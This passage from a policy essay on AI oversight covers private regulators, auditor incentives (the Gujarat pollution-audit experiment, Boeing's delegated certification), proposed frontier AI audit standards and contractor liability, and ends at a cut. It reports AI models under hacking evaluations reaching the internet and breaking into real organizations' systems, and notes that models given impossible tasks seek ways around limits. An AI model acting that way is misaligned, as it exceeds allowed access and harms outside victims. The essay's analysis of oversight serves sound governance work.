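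Ball proposes instead that several private bodies compete. The government would authorize and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met the body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models. Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency and to find funding more easily. If one body performed badly, others would be available.

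Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an earlier case for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They acknowledge that a private regulator selling its services to AI companies might help them cheat on the government's goals. Auditors paid by the companies they check face the same temptation. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government's task gets easier, because it can watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies.

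That reply doesn't work well for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. With five private regulators, the government might have as many regulators to supervise as there are developers. Competition could also favour the most lenient regulator, since developers choose which one to join. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the legal protection he proposes for developers creates another problem. A developer that failed its assessment would lose its protection from lawsuits, which gives it a greater stake in a favourable result. By Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, it would then pay more to get one. The case for private bodies is better where they supply expertise and a public authority makes the final decision.

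Dickinson opposes AI-specific laws in general because, he argues, large technology companies will shape any rules written for them. He would rely on older, general laws against fraud and negligence, which no AI company helped write. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this argument some support, since the state's general laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. But such suits usually come after the harm, and they don't require a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

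The charge of capture is too easy to make, because critics can say that large companies wanted a strict rule to keep out small ones or that they weakened a lenient one. Wei and colleagues note that some of the companies and investors who complain of capture seem to have their own interests at stake. The accusation deserves attention only when it comes with evidence about a particular rule, and the same evidence should count whether the rule was too strict or too weak.

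### Letting outsiders enforce the rules

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who devised the pyramid of sanctions, also proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in enforcement. A group would see the same information as the regulator, join the regulator's negotiations with the company, and could sue if it failed to act. A company would then have less to gain from a friendly official, because the group could still bring the case.

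In the earlier example, the official's silence was worth $2 million to the company. If a public-interest group had a 50% chance of finding and reporting the same proof, silence would be worth only $1 million on average, and an honest report would need to bring the official only $500,000. This works only if the group can investigate for itself, because a group that relies on what the official chooses to share won't find the hidden proof.

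*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) examines a weaker version, in which advocacy groups act as watchdogs at public hearings and can get a proposed rule changed. The benefit depends partly on how well the groups do this job.

American environmental law already gives citizens more than hearings. The Clean Water Act lets them sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so the Midas Project couldn't ask a court to settle its dispute with OpenAI over the wording of the company's framework.

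Private lawsuits have their own problems. California used to let anyone sue under the unfair-competition law that it is now using against OpenAI, but voters restricted that right in 2004 after some law firms had sued large numbers of small businesses over trivial breaches to collect settlements. AI developers can afford better lawyers than small businesses can, but constant lawsuits would give them another reason to keep their promises vague. A group that opposes all AI development might also refuse a reasonable settlement that a regulator would accept.

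Companies can also influence or exhaust the watchdogs. Many AI safety groups depend on the same few philanthropic funders, so a change in those funders' priorities could silence several groups at once. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode and asked about their funding to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Answering such demands is expensive for a small organization. Ayres and Braithwaite thought groups should compete for the watchdog role, so that another could replace one that had become too close to the industry.

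Access to information is the hardest part to adapt to AI, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. California could avoid most of this danger by letting approved groups sue only over a developer's published framework and statements, and having a judge decide which confidential records they may see. Enforcement of a developer's published promises would then no longer depend on one official's willingness to act, although the right to sue would not uncover a fault that the company had hidden from everyone.

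## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a company against a standard. It can often read records that a campaign group can't, because it signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only its conclusions. In certification, the outside body also issues a certificate, which the company may need before it can sell a product. In delegated oversight, a government hands a public checking task to private bodies or to the company's own staff.

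An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how often it can break into a test network. An audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, for example by running the hacking tests it promised and then adding the safeguards that the results showed were needed. A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous.

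### What an honest report costs the auditor

In most audit markets the client chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor that reports a failure may lose the client, while one with a name for leniency may attract others. A purely self-interested auditor will hide a failure when:

r × V > d × L

Here r is how much an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the profit the auditor expects from that client in later years. The chance that someone exposes a false report is d, and L is what the auditor would then lose. If V is $2.5 million and r is 40 percentage points, an honest unfavorable report costs the auditor $1 million on average. If d is 5%, L must exceed $20 million for honesty to pay, and many small audit firms aren't worth that much.

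Some clients want a strict auditor. A company trying to convince investors or insurers gains little from a clean report from a firm that passes everyone. But a company that buys an audit only because the law demands one has more reason to look for a cheap and lenient firm.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best test of this conflict. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

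The old system had strong safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the audits useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

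In 2009 and 2010 the researchers put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

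The researchers also had the colleges test a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept airborne particles within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

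Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Surprise checks may have helped too, since auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there was checked. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors whose work nobody checked could have kept the money and gone on inventing figures.

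Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that these extreme readings were real, because the same plants had records of violations.

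Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern arose because the regulator saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits led a plant to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

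Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed amount. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection and bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs a central fund, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

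There is a good case for trying something similar in AI, but the Gujarat result depended on conditions that AI lacks. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that an auditor was careless or dishonest. Honest auditors might still disagree about whether a developer could contain a deceptive model. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each seasonal visit to a plant took about a day. An AI auditor may need months to understand one developer's systems.

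### Boeing's own staff as the regulator's representatives

A government can also delegate checks to the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has done this for decades. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than a visiting official would.

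From 2009 Boeing ran a unit whose members checked designs against federal rules and could approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected these employees, paid them and decided their promotions. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 40 people supervised it.

The unit did much of the certification work for the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic.

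Faulty sensor readings set off Boeing's control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) traces the crashes to two failures in how parts of a larger system worked together. Boeing had updated the software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained for the errors that followed.

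An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's certification work independently, and that there were signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In September 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded reported undue pressure. It also found that Boeing representatives had known of safety problems and not told the FAA.

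Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The House committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so hiring more FAA staff would not have been enough. Delegation was still a problem, because a representative who reported a serious fault risked angering the people who set their salary.

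Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of these units at makers of large aircraft and provides advisers whom members can consult directly. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems and can face penalties for interfering with unit members. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish members through decisions about salary and layoff order. A rule protecting an AI developer's in-house safety assessors would need to cover salary and layoff decisions as well as dismissal.

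### Proposed standards for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It divides audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. At Level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.

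Auditors at Level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is yet technically or organizationally feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

One proposal for protecting auditors' independence would require disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. It would also use standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It recommends urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

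A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from compulsory audits. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely rather than dismiss it, because they also have more experience of checking frontier developers than almost anyone else.

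Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise, an annual audit, such as the one in Illinois, could leave customers relying on a report about safeguards the developer has since replaced.

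Research on AI auditing often doesn't make clear who the auditor is. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues examined 58 documents about audits of how AI models work with other software, people and organizations. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters were internal. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits are more like evaluations than like aviation audits, which require an outside auditor and a fixed standard.

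The researchers searched for documents in November 2024, and about two thirds of those they included proposed a way to audit rather than reporting an actual audit. The review therefore provides little evidence about how often AI companies hire independent auditors today. It does show that AI research has no accepted meaning of "independent audit" for lawmakers to rely on when they write the term into a statute.

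### Who picks the auditor in Illinois and California

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor. The developer therefore chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

The act bans financial interests and result-based fees, but an auditor on a flat fee can still lose future contracts by reporting a company's failures. The act's penalties apply to large developers, so a case against an auditor that overlooked an obvious breach would probably have to rely on general laws on fraud or negligence.

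Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more directly with the auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers and revoke the designation of any that did the job badly. Certification was voluntary and would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits, much like the arrangement Ball proposed. Both texts gave the state some power over auditors but still let companies choose which auditor to use.

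### Time, access and personal ties

AI evaluators already depend on developers for testing time as well as money. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but received four and reduced the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

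Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois audit doesn't do this, because it checks only compliance. If a developer had promised in its framework to hire outside evaluators, an auditor could confirm that it had done so even if the evaluators had only four days.

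METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free access to their products and unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, because readers can take them into account. The disclosures also show that changing who pays an evaluator would not make it fully independent if the developer could still withdraw the evaluator's access.

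In September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest because it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. A critical report might put that work at risk even if the evaluation fee were guaranteed. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict.

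Complete separation between auditors and AI companies may be impossible for now. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI evaluations, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met each other during their careers.

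### Reforming a market with few auditors

Gujarat's main remedy was to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. This brings r close to zero in the condition above, because an auditor no longer loses its next contract by reporting honestly. But random assignment needs a pool of qualified firms. If six firms can audit a frontier developer and four of them already do other work for it, the regulator can choose between only two. The developer could even disqualify a strict firm by giving it a consulting contract.

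A regulator could prevent this by barring firms in the pool from other paid work for any frontier developer. In such a small field, that might force some of the best evaluators to choose between auditing and the testing contracts that support them. A milder rule would let them keep existing contracts but bar new ones unless the regulator approved an exception.

Pooled fees are easier to arrange. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and a legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge. A regulator would then pay the auditor, at a rate high enough for the work. The developers might still lobby together for cheaper and shallower audits, but no single developer could reward or punish its own auditor through the fee. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, as METR's disclosures show.

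Rotation limits V, the future profit an auditor risks by being honest. It did little in Gujarat's old system, where plants had to change auditors after three years but could choose another lenient one. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt it. American law instead requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, while the firm can stay.

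Frequent rotation would be particularly expensive in AI because each new auditor would have to learn how the developer's systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for markets where this initial work is expensive. A regulator could appoint an AI auditor for a single term of perhaps four years and let the developer dismiss it early only with official consent. The auditor's report would then not affect its prospects with that developer, although it might still hope for work from other developers.

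Making auditors liable for false reports increases their potential losses, but only up to what a firm owns. The threat of a penalty that could close a firm is also less credible when few others could replace it. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and American prosecutors later worried about causing another to collapse. An AI regulator with six qualified auditors would face the same difficulty. It could instead fine a firm, or ban the individuals responsible and let the rest of the firm continue.

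Heavy liability could also discourage new firms from entering the market. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practice. Without that condition, the protection would remove one of the few deterrents to writing a false report.

Some economists expect a market with few audit firms to produce better audits, since each firm has a larger reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept the argument in principle, but note that highly concentrated American markets have produced unreliable reports when nobody supervised them. AI auditors also have few potential clients. If losing one developer makes the others less willing to hire the auditor, r × V may be larger than for an accountant with hundreds of clients.

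Rechecking audits depends less on the number of firms. If a public body re-examined a random 20% of audits and caught every false one in that sample, the auditor in the first example would need only about $5 million at stake, instead of $20 million, for honesty to be more profitable. The checkers could start with facts on which two competent teams should agree, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every internal agent or whether the developer ran a promised test before release. A judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer would be much harder to check, so a regulator could require the auditor to record its evidence and reasoning, and have a second team review them.

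## Who answers for a contractor's failure

A developer's safety also depends on contractors other than auditors, and a mistake by one of them can hurt people who have no contract with anyone involved. The law treats most of these firms as independent contractors, which means the client specifies the result and the contractor decides how to produce it, whereas an employee works under the employer's direction.

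An employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. Under American common law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. The contractor controls the work, so courts expect it to prevent accidents, buy insurance and include the cost in its price.

One exception is a non-delegable duty, which stays with the client even if it hires a competent contractor to perform it. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a driver had a non-delegable duty to have working brakes. She was therefore liable for a crash after her brakes failed, although a mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and she had no reason to suspect his work.

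Some work, such as blasting next to houses, is dangerous without special precautions, and the client can be liable if the contractor fails to take them. A client is also liable for its own negligence in choosing an incompetent contractor or in carrying out any part of the work it keeps under its own control.

Legal responsibility determines who pays or faces a penalty after an accident. Practical control is the power to prevent the accident, for example by closing a network connection or stopping a test. The driver in *Maloney* was legally responsible but had little control over the repair. Making a client responsible can still improve safety if the client can choose a better contractor, inspect the work or refuse to pay for it, but it achieves much less if the client can't tell good work from bad.

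### What the contract leaves out

In a 1997 article mainly about private prisons, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed how outsourcing can lower quality even when the contractor keeps to its contract. Their argument depends on the contract being incomplete, meaning it doesn't specify everything that matters. A government can specify the number of beds in a prison, but it can't easily specify how well guards should judge when to use force.

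In their model, a contractor puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but does damage to quality worth b(e), and the improvements are worth β(i). Leaving out fixed amounts, the combined gain to the client and the contractor is:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

The contractor instead maximises:

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

In the model, the contractor keeps all the savings from cutting costs but has to bargain with the client for payment for any improvement. The two are assumed to split the improvement's value equally. The contractor ignores b(e), the damage its cuts cause, because the contract doesn't forbid those cuts.

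Suppose that effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves 4√e and does 3√e of damage, with all amounts in units of $10,000. The contractor does best with $40,000 of effort, which saves $80,000 and leaves it $40,000 ahead. But the cuts also do $60,000 of damage, so the two parties together are $20,000 worse off. Together they would do best with $2,500 of effort, which saves $20,000 and does $15,000 of damage.

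In the model, an employee needs permission to make the same cuts, so the employer can weigh the damage first. But the employee gets less of the reward for a good idea, so they put less effort into finding one.

In this model, the client cares about the whole loss of quality, but an AI developer bears only part of the harm from an accident. So even if the developer could write the missing safety term into the contract, it might not pay the higher price the contractor would charge.

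Payment terms can also distort a contractor's work. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine tasks the client can measure with tasks it can't. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If a developer pays a testing firm for each completed evaluation, the firm earns nothing for time spent checking that the test network is closed. The developer could pay a flat fee, or pay someone else just to check the network.

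Outsourcing is safer when the client can measure what matters, or when a specialist has seen more ways for the work to go wrong than the client's staff. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny also favour contractors where improvements are valuable and cost-cutting does little damage. For AI testing, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that outside partners offer more varied tests than the company could build alone and that they assess its models independently. A developer that did all its testing in-house would have more control over the test environment but would lose that independence.

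### Deepwater Horizon

Several companies shared the dangerous work that ended in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and made the main decisions about its design. Transocean owned the drilling rig and supplied most of the crew, including those who watched the well for signs of escaping oil and gas. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well.

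On 20 April 2010, gas rose from the well and exploded, killing 11 people, none of them BP employees. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

Several of the failures involved more than one company. The cement did not seal the well. Halliburton's earlier laboratory tests had suggested that the mix was unstable, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew then misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. That morning BP had sent home a crew from Schlumberger, another contractor, that had been waiting to check the cement.

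BP was renting the rig for about half a million dollars a day, so delays were expensive. The commission concluded that many of the three companies' risky decisions saved them time and money, whether or not anyone intended to trade safety for savings.

In September 2014 federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67% of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the two contractors negligent. These percentages did not determine what each company paid, because BP had promised in the drilling contract to cover Transocean's liability for pollution from the well. The court enforced that promise for compensation to outsiders, but not for punitive damages or civil penalties. If a contract could shift penalties too, a contractor would have less reason to take care in the work it controls.

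Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US offshore regulator dealt almost entirely with the companies that leased or operated wells. In October 2011 its successor cited Transocean and Halliburton as well as BP, the first time the Interior Department had cited a contractor that was not a well's operator. It relied on a regulation that made the person "actually performing the activity" jointly responsible for complying. Separate rules adopted in 2010 required operators to assess their contractors' safety records and skills.

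The courts later rejected the regulator's approach. After an explosion killed three workers on another Gulf platform in 2012, prosecutors charged contractors with breaking the offshore rules. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of those charges because the rules applied to lessees and operators, not contractors, and the government had read them that way for decades. A safety authority that wants to penalize contractors therefore needs a law that clearly covers them.

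### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, tests how well AI models can hack. It had about 45 employees and had raised roughly $80 million, according to *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* in The Indian Express. During tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had internet access they should not have had and broke into the systems of real organizations.

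*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular described the four companies' cases as one issue and said it told the developers in late July. That fits OpenAI's case, since OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular notified it on 29 July. But Anthropic had found its own cases on 23 and 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Neither company had known about the open connection before Anthropic's review, which Anthropic began only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's other clients therefore learned of the fault after a competitor had looked for incidents similar to that attack.

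| Developer | When the intrusions happened | How it learned of them | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in January; the other three in or after April | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July for three; 9 September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | No date given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular | First week of August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

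EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) gives the date of Meta's intrusion, and StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports Meta's statement that Irregular had alerted it. Constantin places the incidents in May, but the companies' own dates range from January to early July, so the problem seems to have lasted about six months, perhaps with interruptions.

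Irregular and the developers each controlled part of the tests. Irregular hosted the environment, and its engineers made up a name for a target company that turned out to match a real internet domain. The developers supplied models without the usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests would measure the models' full ability. In its instructions, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look.

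Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests live and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It is treating the repairs as if they were its responsibility alone. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that a company-wide security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured, citing time pressures. The fault fits Holmström and Milgrom's account of unmeasured work, but Irregular's payment terms aren't public and may have had nothing to do with it.

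The companies' accounts also conflict. Irregular traced the cases to a single test scenario, according to CTech, while Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Woodward, an academic quoted by The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If the fault was limited to one scenario, only the old tests that used it should need checking, but if the whole environment was open, every test run in it needs checking.

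The Record noted that Irregular gave no total number of cases. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). None of the companies answered Martin's questions about possible lawsuits or contact with the police. Outsiders can't count the victims, because OpenAI and Anthropic each described a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, but neither said whether it was the same one.

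Irregular had some reason for its silence, since its audit was still under way and naming a victim could invite more attacks. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular focuses mainly on one case on the grounds that its clients had already described most of the findings. But each client can describe only its own tests, and only Irregular can say how many tests the fault affected.

A victim's simplest claim would be that Irregular was negligent in leaving the connection open. Claims against the developers would be harder. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as trusted by top AI labs, so hiring it was probably not careless. A developer that used it again without checking the repairs would have a weaker defence. A victim could also argue that running a hacking model without its safeguards is dangerous enough to make the developer liable for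 Irregular's lapse, or that the developer was itself careless in failing to monitor the model. It is uncertain how courts will apply these exceptions to AI testing.

### What AI laws require of contractors

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 places safety duties on a firm just because it tests a frontier model for a developer.

The EU Act puts the duties on the model's provider, which includes a company that has others develop a model and markets it under its own name. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by outsourcing the work. But the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so one that chose and supervised its contractor carefully could argue that only the contractor was negligent.

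The Act requires a company that makes a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with its component suppliers on what information and technical help they will give. This requirement does not cover a firm hired to test a general-purpose model.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The disclosed intrusions may not have been serious enough to qualify. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue over whether a test that was meant to be sealed counts as a real-world one when its network is accidentally open.

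SB 53 affects contractors mainly through what developers promise in their safety frameworks. If a developer's framework said that its contract testers verify that every environment is isolated, and a tester skipped the check, the Attorney General could seek a penalty under the act from the developer but not from the contractor.

Developers usually won't have to tell California about an intrusion that injures nobody. The act doesn't require contractors to report anything, although they can send the state a report as members of the public.

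European data-protection law goes further by requiring a company that handles personal data for a client to tell the client about a breach without undue delay. Regulators can fine the company directly if it doesn't. The law also lists terms that their contract must contain. A similar AI rule could require a testing firm to notify every affected client and one public authority. Under such a rule, the authority would have received a single account of the Irregular fault soon after its discovery, instead of reading four companies' separate announcements over seven weeks. This duty would cost a small firm much less than liability for every accident. Such liability could drive some of the few qualified testers out of business.

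### Contract terms for AI testing

Developers don't need to wait for a law to improve their contracts. A commentary in SC Media points out that testing contracts usually cover a particular engagement and overlook the infrastructure that several clients share. It proposes three terms:

- **A record of each run.** The testing firm would note the version of the environment, the network rules, the approved targets, and which model and safeguards it used.
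- **A duty to notify.** If the firm found a serious fault in an environment, it would have to tell every client whose tests had used it, even if the fault came to light during another client's test.
- **A right to re-examine past tests.** A client could ask the firm to identify which of its old runs had used the faulty settings.

Anthropic's January case shows why the records matter. The company found it only in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A list of the runs that had used the open environment might have narrowed the search considerably. A smaller client without its own transcripts would depend entirely on the contractor's records. These terms would not have prevented the first intrusion, because nobody had noticed the fault.

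Preventing failures requires other terms. In August Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The instructions must state which targets and actions are allowed, and a live monitor should alert a person and end the test if the model goes beyond them. Anthropic says it now follows the same practices internally. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements for outside testing, including how testers report incidents.

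These practices let a developer check some of the contractor's work that would otherwise go unmeasured. A developer learns little from a promise that "the environment is isolated", but it can ask for the dated result of an isolation test done before each run. The contract could let the developer withhold payment if that result is missing.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If both prefer to keep an intrusion quiet, the victim usually can't enforce a notification clause. The parties could give affected outsiders the right to sue, but they have little reason to. A developer that needs results before a launch may also accept weak terms from a contractor. Legally required minimum terms would protect outsiders more reliably than bargaining.

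### Who gains from a safer supplier

A supplier's investment in safety can benefit many customers at once, but the supplier may be unable to charge them for the full benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models this problem for a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses.

In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much to spend on making its AI model safer. Each business then negotiates a fee for using the AI model, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. The businesses pay for any accidents, so a safer AI model is worth more to them and the provider can charge more for it. How much more depends on bargaining. If $10 million of extra safety work saved the businesses $16 million but the provider could raise its fees by only half the saving, it would decline to do the work because it would spend $10 million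 to earn $8 million.

Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest too little to maximise either the industry's total profit or the wider benefit to the market. Competition generally leads the businesses that use the model to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

In Tsoy's model, a compulsory minimum level of safety raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or to its customers. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, a weak rule for one company lowered overall safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of safety costs and to their not modelling competition or bargaining over fees directly. Minimum standards may therefore backfire in some markets, but this is not a general objection to them. Even in Tsoy's model, strict rules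 reduce profits, may slow adoption and could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and testing contractors. It covers errors such as bad advice or toxic answers, which more safety training can reduce. Still, a firm like Irregular faces a similar problem. A better check of its shared test environment would protect all four developers, but no single developer has a reason to pay for the benefit to the other three, and the organizations that the AI models broke into took no part in the negotiations. The developers could agree to share the cost of a common standard for test environments. In August, Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing, but as of 3 November it had not announced a publication date.

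## Ownership, limited liability and managers' incentives

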